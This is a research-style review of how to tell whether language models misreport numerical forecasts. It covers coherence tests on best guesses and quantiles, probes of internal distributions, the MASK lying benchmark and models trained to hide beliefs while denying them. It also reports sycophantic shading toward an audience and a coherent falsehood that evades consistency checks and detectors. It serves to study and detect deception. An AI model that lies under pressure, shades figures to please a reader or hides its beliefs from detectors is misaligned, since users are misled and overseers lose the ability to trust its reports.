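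Failing the tests doesn't prove dishonesty either. A model that believes one patient has a 26% chance of disease and another 34% might round both to 30% in its report but diagnose only the second. Its decisions would then carry information that its stated probabilities lack, even though it was trying to report its beliefs accurately. Random variation between sessions could have the same effect.

### One belief behind many answers

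Halved probabilities would be easier to detect if the researcher knew the probability at which the model was supposed to act. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) set that probability themselves. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, three asking how likely the event was and 13 asking for a decision.

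Twelve of the decision prompts set a threshold in one of three equivalent ways. An instruction to act if the probability is at least 20% sets the same threshold as a statement that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or a bet that wins four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether they could predict a model's answers from a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, predictions based on this number ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

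Suppose a model stated half its real probabilities but acted on the real ones. If told to act at 20%, it would seem to act at 10%. GPT-5.6 Terra, a strong 2026 model, acted close to the instructed thresholds. This is good evidence that it wasn't uniformly shading its stated probabilities on these tasks, although the prompts gave it little reason to. The weaker models Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B followed the thresholds less closely, and the probabilities at which they acted shifted with the wording. When the prompt described a bet, models often needed a higher probability to act. A tester who used only bets could mistake that reluctance for a misreported belief.

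*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea to infer a model's belief from its decisions alone. If a model acts at every threshold up to 40% but not at 50%, its decisions imply a probability between the two. In its tests, stated and inferred probabilities matched more closely for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. This method could also check the event probabilities that a model's quantiles imply. Both studies used only events that either happen or don't.

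The same model can also reach different beliefs in different sessions. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A best guess and a median from separate sessions may therefore contradict each other even if each accurately reflects the belief the model reached in that session.

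Averaging repeated answers can reduce this variation. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) takes the mean of five separately stated probabilities as the model's belief, using a prompt that mentions no actions or payoffs. This method assumes that the model answers truthfully when nothing is at stake.

### Reading a distribution before the model writes

Piskorz and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state contains a forecast before the model writes any of its answer. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, a series of numbers to continue, and recorded the internal state of its last eight processing layers at the end of the series. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the distribution of the model's next number from that state.

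The main training data consisted of about 66,000 artificial series, each with 100 sampled continuations. Because the values ranged from fractions to thousands, the probe predicted the order of magnitude separately from the rest of the number. It got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. A single reading of the internal state was enough to closely recover the mean and median.

Another version of the probe predicted seven quantiles, from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th. Its 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's own sampled answers, and its 50% intervals contained between 48% and 53%. These figures don't measure how accurately the model forecast the true values. On one set of series, the probe's estimate of the mean predicted the true next value about as accurately as an average of 20 to 25 sampled answers did.

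The probe worked less well on unfamiliar data. When it had trained on real series from the same collections, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers. Coverage fell to 82% on collections it hadn't seen, and to 68% when it had trained only on artificial series. The probe also uses a separate part to predict each quantile, so its predicted quantiles could cross, as separately fitted regression lines can. Such a crossing would be an error in the probe, not necessarily a contradiction in the model.

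### Whether the sampling distribution is a belief

One can reasonably argue that this distribution is a belief when a model continues a series. The next number the model writes is its forecast of the next value, and the distribution exists before the model writes anything. If the model also wrote a 90th percentile far below the one in its internal state, that would suggest the written percentile left out some of the forecast's uncertainty.

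The case is weaker when a prompt asks for a best guess, because the spread of the sampled answers is then a poor measure of how uncertain the outcome is.

The distribution is also a poor guide to honesty, because it describes what the model is about to say. If a prompt leads a model to add ten days to every delivery forecast, its sampled answers will centre on the inflated figure, and a probe trained to predict those answers will recover that figure too. To reveal a lie, a probe would have to find an estimate that differed from the coming answer, which Piskorz and colleagues didn't look for.

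*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) uses "model belief" to mean the token probabilities behind a model's choices. When the researchers instead asked the model to state its choice probabilities, the resulting demand curve was markedly different. They suggest that models may be unable to state these probabilities accurately, much as people struggle to say exactly how strong their preferences are. If so, a gap between written and internal probabilities can come from a model's limited ability to report the internal ones.

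Smolin and Wilder's approach suggests calling a model's distribution a belief if it predicts what the model does in other tasks. Llama-2-7B's distribution might meet that standard, but Piskorz and colleagues didn't compare it with the model's decisions or written quantiles. Until someone does, it is safer to call it a distribution of outputs.

### Separating lies from errors

The MASK benchmark infers a model's belief from its answers to neutral questions. Most of its 1,500 examples pair a neutral question with a prompt that pressures the model to say something false about the same fact, for instance in a press statement, without telling it to lie. The model answers the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts it also answers two related questions. If these answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement under pressure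 as a lie.

Of the models tested in early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (correlation −0.60). GPT-4o also tended to admit its lies when a follow-up question removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Excluding evasive responses, its answers agreed with the benchmark's classification 84% of the time. This suggests most of these contradictions weren't simple mistakes.

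Sampling only one response per prompt can still miss lies. GPT-4o's lying rate rose to 63% when Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if any of the ten responses was a lie.

Later studies have tested other models on the benchmark. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public version on 12 models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high for honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score from 54% to 76–81% by adjusting the model's internal activity. The gains were smaller in the category that invites models to invent statistics.

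MASK includes numerical facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, but no forecasts. A settled fact has one correct value. A model that gives 11.4% in every neutral answer and 5% under pressure has contradicted a definite belief. But two best guesses about next year's rate could differ because the model was uncertain or because one was a mean and the other a median.

A model's answer to a neutral question also may not show what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training might have changed its belief or taught it to give the response automatically. They examined seven earlier families of models that developers had trained to behave deceptively or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying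 about.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model treated every user as female. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but when a user asked directly about their gender, it answered that it had no information about it. The translation is useful evidence because it depends on the belief without being a statement about it.

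Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is unavoidably circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need a setting in which it reveals its belief, so they can study only lies that are detectable in at least one setting. The paper's experiments used trivia, hidden behaviours and facts about the user, not numerical forecasts.

### Shading a number

The most closely related numerical experiment gave the models the true value, so they had nothing to forecast. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and had them send a message to a receiver who wanted to act on that number. Under the stated payoffs, the model did best if the receiver acted on a number that was slightly higher by a set amount, which was sometimes zero. When the amount was zero, the models reported the number exactly. Otherwise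 they usually added the amount, so 0.40 became 0.44 if the amount was 0.04. Telling them that honesty was important made almost no difference.

These models weren't mistaken about the number, but their messages may not have been attempts to mislead. The task allowed any message, so a model could have been recommending its own ideal action instead of reporting what it had seen. The reasoning models could at least distinguish the receiver's ideal action from their own. When asked for the two actions outside the game, they got both right 91% of the time.

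Shading can also move an answer away from what the user already thinks. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company that wants its model to seem as reliable on every topic as the company advertises. Suppose the user expects a delivery in 20 days and the model's own mean is 40. An answer of 30 would be sycophantic and an answer of 50 would be exaggerated. Answers far from the user's expectation make a model look reliable, because a reliable model gives more weight to its evidence and less to prior expectations.

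If users check every answer equally often, the company's best policy is therefore to exaggerate. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does better by moving some answers towards what users expect. This is a theory of a company's incentives, and Cheng and Reshidi didn't test whether models behave this way. It implies that a tester who looks only for flattery could miss answers shaded away from what users expect.

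A model may also move towards a user's view because it treats that view as evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two models from the GPT-5.6 family and two from the Claude 5 family. They added a user's wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that the models had otherwise answered correctly, and told the model either that the user would see its response or that only a private grader would. The user's claim had a similar effect in both cases on all four models.

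If the models had kept their original answers and agreed only to please the user, the private grader should have reduced the effect. However, both versions of the prompt said that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have weakened any motive to please. The models also deferred more to credible outside sources than to the user, which fits the idea that they were weighing evidence, even if they did it badly.

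Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured a similar effect on stated probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation would end a certain way. They used a neutral prompt, one that attributed an opinion to a third party, and one that attributed the same opinion to the user. The models tended to shift their probabilities further when the opinion was the user's, and the paper counts this extra shift as sycophancy. It makes no claim about the model's internal state, so the shift could be a false report of the model's belief or a real but excessive change in that belief.

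The wording of a request can also affect a model's estimates. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment in which two coding agents analysed four published data sets that had shown no significant effect. The agents' estimates stayed stable when the user asked for significant results, but not when the user presented the request as a way of bounding uncertainty. The paper also found that pressure changed the tone of models' reports far more widely than the facts in them. A model could therefore present unchanged numbers in a misleading way, which comparing its best guess with its quantiles would not detect.

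### What each cause predicts

These experiments suggest several explanations for a gap between a best guess and the stated median. Each predicts a different pattern over many forecasts.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Misreports a belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The guess is above the median about as often as below it, and averaging repeated answers shrinks the gap | No |
| Misread instructions | The same error recurs with one wording and disappears with a clearer one | No |
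| A different target | The gap follows the skew: a mean is usually on the side of the longer tail, and a mode on the other side | No |
| Different information | The gap appears when one prompt contains a remark that the other lacks, whoever will read the answer | No |
| Shading towards an audience | The gap follows what the audience wants or expects, and shrinks when the audience can't see the answer | Yes |
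| A coherent falsehood | There is no gap | Yes |

Some of these patterns overlap, so, as with professional forecasters, the direction of the gap between the best guess and the median doesn't show its cause. The permit forecast has a median of 40 days and a longer tail of slow decisions, so a best guess of 35 could be an honest mode or a median lowered to please an applicant in a hurry. In a sales forecast with a longer tail of high values, a guess above the median could be an honest mean or an attempt to please the sales manager.

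Noise is the easiest explanation to rule out because it should average away over repeated sessions. A misread instruction is harder to rule out because it can produce the same error every time. For instance, the conflicting definitions of a best guess in Renda and colleagues' prompts could produce a consistent gap without any intention to mislead.

### Whether there is a belief to misreport

Some contradictions suggest that a model has no single belief about the quantity. Suppose a model gives a median of 40 days in one session and a 90th percentile of 30 in another, and makes similar reversals on neutral questions about rainfall and bird species. Each number may be just a response to its own prompt. If so, the model has no settled forecast to misreport, and calling either answer a lie would be wrong. MASK records inconsistent neutral answers as "no belief" for this reason. In Smolin and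 Wilder's study, one underlying number predicted the weaker models' answers poorly, which offers some support for this interpretation.

On the opposing view, a contradiction can reveal shading if it appears selectively. Suppose a model's best guess matches its median in 95 of 100 neutral forecasts, but falls below the median in 60 of 100 when the prompt mentions that the client hopes for a fast delivery, while the percentiles stay the same. General incoherence wouldn't explain why the contradictions appear mainly when the client has a preference, or why they all favour the client. MASK also relies on this reasoning, since it identifies a lie when a model answers neutral prompts consistently but gives a different answer under pressure.

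The argument that an incoherent model has nothing to misreport doesn't hold for every incoherent model. A planner who can't decide whether the median is 35 or 45 days has no exact belief about it, but would still be lying if they told a customer it was 20. Yamin and colleagues also note that a decision-maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability. The argument is less convincing still for the strongest recent models, whose answers about yes-or-no events are consistent with something close to a single belief. It is not yet known whether this is also true of their forecasts of quantities.

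Selective contradictions are better evidence of shading, but they don't prove it. The model might treat the client's hope as a sign that the supplier has promised fast delivery, or as an instruction to describe the best realistic case. Shapira and colleagues' results make a sincere update hard to dismiss. The case for shading would be much stronger if the gap disappeared when the model believed the client would never see the answer.

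### The coherent falsehood

A model can misreport its whole forecast without contradicting itself if it changes every answer consistently. Suppose its real percentiles for the permit are 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 days, but it subtracts ten from each and states 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 days, with a best guess of 30. The stated percentiles are in order, the best guess equals the median, and no set of bets against these answers guarantees a profit. This would be easy for the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment, which reliably added a fixed amount to a number. A model that gives all its answers together could also write a misleading best guess first and then fit the percentiles around it.

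Coherence tests therefore catch only shading that leaves part of the forecast unchanged. If a model is trained to avoid contradictions but not also rewarded for truthful answers, it might continue to shade its forecasts without contradicting itself.

Other evidence could still reveal that a model's consistent answers misstate its beliefs. The model might give its real forecast in a neutral session, or make decisions that fit a 40-day median better than a 30-day one. Repeated deliveries later than forecast would show that the forecasts were wrong, but an honest, overoptimistic model would produce the same record.

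If the model also acts on the false forecast in every test, only its reasoning or internal activity could reveal the real one, and current methods of detecting it are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors that read models' internal activity or token probabilities. The detectors' typical accuracy was 81% to 85% when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only 50% to 65% on the models trained to hide a belief, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that read the written reasoning of the latter reached 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning stated the belief openly.

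## How to run a test and read its results

No published study appears to have asked language models for best guesses and quantiles, varied who would read them, and checked whether both changed. A full procedure for this test is therefore a proposal, although researchers have already used most of its parts on other kinds of forecast.

The test can be run without knowing the outcomes, so it works even for questions that nobody can check for years. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about one-day stock returns two, five and ten years in the future. The guaranteed profit against its answers averaged 0.007 to 0.008 per unit staked, compared with 0.002 for the next day's returns.

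### Writing the questions

A tester should first remove the reasons a point prediction and stated quantiles could differ without contradicting each other. If the question is when a delivery will arrive, the prompt should specify the unit (calendar days from the order), the possible range (0 to 200, if the order lapses after 200 days), the rounding (whole days) and the statistic that the best guess should report. The median is the most convenient choice because the tester can compare it directly with the stated 50th percentile.

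The test should include some questions with a known distribution. For example, the tester can list 100 past delivery times and state that the next one will be a random draw from them. If the model gets the median wrong, the error can't come from uncertainty about the world.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026) used a similar control in *OptimismBench*. They asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. When the prompt stated the success rate, every model repeated it, and the two probabilities added to 100%. Without a stated rate, the totals were 4 to 17 percentage points too high for 14 models and 5 to 8 points too low for two Claude models.

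### Collecting the answers

The tester needs four sets of answers to each question:

- the best guess alone
- all the percentiles in one list
- each percentile in its own session
- the best guess and the percentiles together

When a model gives its best guess and its quantiles in the same answer, it can fit each number to the earlier ones, so the answer mainly tests arithmetic and formatting. Half of these joint prompts should therefore ask for the best guess first and half should ask for it last.

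Asking for the point prediction and the quantiles in separate sessions tests whether the forecast is stable across sessions. A contradiction within a single answer that gives both suggests that the model misunderstood the task or made a slip. If contradictions appear only between sessions, either the forecast is unstable or the prompts led the model to consider different things.

Asking for a distribution can also change the forecast. In one experiment, Jhang asked models for several estimates, with or without a weight for each. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Averaging the estimates with those weights rather than equally changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the request itself had made the estimates worse. A best guess given alongside a distribution may therefore differ from one requested alone.

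The tester should repeat each request perhaps five times, using a fresh session each time. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one session. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, so repeats within a session aren't independent.

The tester should keep every raw answer. Jhang allowed one retry after an unreadable answer and kept the first valid attempt. That rule also works for this test, as long as the software counts a list of percentiles in the wrong order as valid.

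### Choosing the measures

Four measures cover most of the contradictions. To compare results across questions, the tester can divide distances in days by the typical gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles in the model's repeated quantile lists.

| Measure | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Crossing size | How far a higher percentile falls below a lower one |
| Nesting failure | Whether a 90% interval fails to contain the 50% interval, when the prompt defines both by their percentiles |
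| Implied percentile | How far it is from 50, when the prompt asks for a median |
| Violation of the mean's bounds | How far a stated mean lies outside the range that the percentiles allow |

Suppose a model states the same percentiles as in the earlier permit forecast, then gives a best guess of 34 days in another session. That guess is 6 days below the median of 40, a gap equal to 7.5% of the spread.

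Whether a 6-day gap is large depends on how much the model's answers vary between sessions. To measure this variation, the tester runs the same prompt in separate sessions and compares the medians. If two of these medians typically differ by 5 days, a single 6-day gap is weak evidence of a contradiction.

Even the direction of the gap between a model's best guess and its median can mislead when taken from a single session. Suppose the median is always 40, while the best guess is 38 in nine sessions out of ten and 58 in the tenth. The best guess averages 40 but is below the median 90% of the time. The tester should therefore look at all the repeats for each question before counting how often the guess is below the median.

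### Changing the audience or the stakes

The honesty part of the test keeps the evidence identically worded and changes what the prompt says about who will read the answer. One prompt mentions no reader, and another adds that the client will see the forecast and hopes for a fast delivery. When the remark about the client is used, it has to appear in the prompts for both the best guess and the percentiles, or the two answers would rest on different information.

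If the model gives the hopeful client a lower best guess but the same percentiles, it may have biased the number that the client is most likely to notice. If the percentiles are lower too, the model has either changed its whole forecast or biased every number it reported.

The prompt without a reader is essential because a contradiction doesn't show which number changed. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but overstating the chance of failure would raise the total just as much.

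Mentioning a reader can change a model's output, whatever the reader wants. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models wrote longer messages when told they had an audience and used more varied words when told someone was monitoring them. The test should therefore include a reader with no preference, a client who hopes for a slow delivery, and a client who hopes for a fast one but won't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues used a private grader for the same purpose.

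Changing the stakes is riskier because it can change the right answer. If a late delivery would cost the client nine times as much per day as an early one, a forecaster asked only for a "best guess" could reasonably give the 90th percentile. If the prompt asks for the median, the stakes shouldn't affect it or any other percentile.

Andrews and Sarkar tried something similar. Their model became less coherent when given a note that the user had invested 10% of their savings in the company, or was scared about what the stock might do. They measured how incoherent the model was, but not whether its probabilities moved towards what the user wanted.

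### Positive controls

If the test finds no shading, the tester needs to know whether it could have found any. As controls, the tester can instruct one copy of the model to lower only its best guess by 10%, leaving the percentiles alone, and a second copy to lower every number by 10%. The test should detect the shading in the first copy but not in the second, whose forecast remains coherent. Repeating this with reductions of 5% and 2% would show how small a change the test can detect.

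Instructing a model to shade its forecasts may make the shading unusually obvious. Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors worked much better on models prompted to lie than on models trained to hide a belief. The tester should therefore also train copies of the model on shaded forecasts.

That training may not work, so the tester has to check each copy against the original model. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave in specific ways and excluded those that hadn't learned to do so.

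### An invented example

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions about delivery times. Every prompt says that the client hopes for a fast delivery and will read the answer, but the prompts don't define "best guess". The best guess is below the median the model states in a separate session in 130 cases and above it in 70. If both outcomes were equally likely and the questions were independent, the expected number of best guesses below the median would be 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. The z-score, which is the distance from the expected number in standard deviations, is (130 − 100) / 7.1 = 4.2. Under those assumptions, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000.

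Balanced noise is therefore an unlikely explanation, but several others remain. Each later version in the table is a request for the median by name, with one other change. All the counts are invented.

| Remaining explanation | Version that tests it | Best guess below the median, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The model reported a mode | Ask for the median by name | 127 |
| The model rounds single numbers down | Ask for the days left before day 200 and convert the answers | 125 |
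| The model gives low best guesses whoever is asking | Leave out the client | 103 |
| Any mention of a client's hopes lowers the best guess | Say that the client hopes for a slow delivery | 74 |
| The model treats the client's hope as evidence | Say that the client won't see the answer | 105 |

Rounding down doesn't explain the gap, because it would have reversed the gap when the model was asked for the days left, where a lower number means a later delivery. The gap also follows the client's preference in both directions and almost disappears when the client can't see the answer, so shading is the best remaining explanation. If the last count had been 125, the model would more likely have been treating the client's hope as a clue about the delivery and giving it more weight in the best guess than in the percentiles.

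#### Correlated questions

The z-score of 4.2 is too high if the questions are related. Suppose they cover 20 suppliers, with ten deliveries each. If the model underestimates one delivery from a supplier, it may well underestimate the others. For groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of r,

corrected z-score = z / √(1 + (m − 1) × r)

The z-score falls to 2.2 with a correlation of 0.3, and to 1.3 with a correlation of 1, where the test effectively has only 20 observations. The tester can also estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole suppliers at random from the data and recalculating the result. Andrews and Sarkar drew 20,000 samples this way, using trading dates instead of suppliers.

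Repeats and near-copies of a question don't count as new questions. In Cho and Koshiyama's data, the particular scenario accounted for 24% of the variation in the totals and its subject area for only 4%.

#### Multiple tests

Testing four models under five conditions means running 20 tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold 64% of the time. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. A z-score of 4.2 would pass the strictest threshold, but one of 2.2 would not.

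The tester should also decide in advance how large an effect would matter. Jhang published the hypotheses, the corrections and the smallest effects of interest before the main data collection. In the first stage of the study, 11 of the 45 tests confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum set for it.

#### Sample size

A test with 200 independent questions has about an 80% chance of detecting a model whose best guess is too low 60% of the time. Detecting a rate of 55% with the same reliability takes about 780 questions. With ten questions per supplier and a correlation of 0.3 within each supplier, both tests would need 3.7 times as many questions.

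Asking each question several times helps if answers vary a lot between sessions. Suppose the best guess and the median each have a standard deviation of 3 days between sessions, and the model lowers its best guess by 1 day. A single guess will be below a single median about 59% of the time, and the tester needs about 220 questions. Averaging five answers of each kind raises the rate to 70% and cuts the number of questions to about 50, although the total number of requests hardly changes. Repeats would help much less with GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always gave the same answer.

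### Coherence as a training target

A developer could also use the test to train a model. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a measure of consistency to the usual training objective. For forecasts, this could be

reward = accuracy score − λ × size of the contradiction

where λ sets how much consistency counts. They recommend keeping the accuracy term because a model can satisfy a consistency measure with useless answers. Andrews and Sarkar suggest the guaranteed betting profit as the measure of contradiction.

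Training of this kind has worked for probabilities of events. Yuan and colleagues used a system based on GPT-5.1 to forecast groups of logically related questions, then trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities using all the forecasts and reasoning in a group. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. On about 1,600 new questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3% and consistency violations fell by 82–90%. When the smaller model was not given the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

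Consistency alone didn't produce this gain. When a language model without the special training reconciled the forecasts, it removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Averaging ten forecasts per question improved the score by 6.6% and removed around half of the violations.

Kim and colleagues similarly trained models to reduce the drift in their repeated answers, with no loss of accuracy. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded only accuracy. Consistency violations fell by 15% overall, and by two-thirds for the rule broken by crossed quantiles, but the model became less consistent about events and their opposites.

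#### Passing without improving

Rewarding a model for agreement doesn't determine which of its answers should change. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate flips of biased coins, then rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips. On coins held back from this second stage, the R² for the match rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In another experiment, they also trained in the opposite direction, changing a model's behaviour to fit the rules it had stated. Both methods increased agreement.

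Suppose a model's actual estimate for a delivery is about 40 days, and it gives 40 as the median but understates its best guess as 30. Raising the best guess to 40 would remove the contradiction, but so would lowering the median and the other percentiles by 10 days. The second change would make the forecast consistent, but all its numbers would then be 10 days lower than the model's actual estimates.

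A model can also make its answers agree by saying very little. Models in the *Self-CTRL* experiments often drifted towards describing their behaviour with the principle "be safe", which hardly any behaviour would contradict. A forecaster could likewise give the same number for its best guess and every percentile, but scoring the percentiles against real outcomes would discourage this.

Consistency training can strengthen unwanted behaviour. Africa and Mani applied seven training methods to their misbehaving models. The training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) in 63% of runs. It reduced agreement with users' mistakes in only 25% of runs and usually increased it. That increase was large in Llama models without instruction training and close to zero in versions with it. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic behaviour but reinforces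 stable behaviour. A model that skews its forecasts in every session might therefore keep doing so, because it would be trained towards its own answers.

Training a model to ignore a reader's hopes could also make it ignore useful information. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to give the same answer with or without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The effect of the training also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training prompts put the hint before the question, and when wrong hints came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the errors they caused.

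A forecaster with similar training might ignore a client's accurate report of a port strike, yet still shift its answer toward the client's hope when that hope comes last in the prompt. The tester should therefore vary where the remark appears and include some remarks that contain real evidence, which should change both the best guess and the percentiles. The tester should also keep some versions of the test out of training, because a model trained on every version may have learned only how to pass the test.
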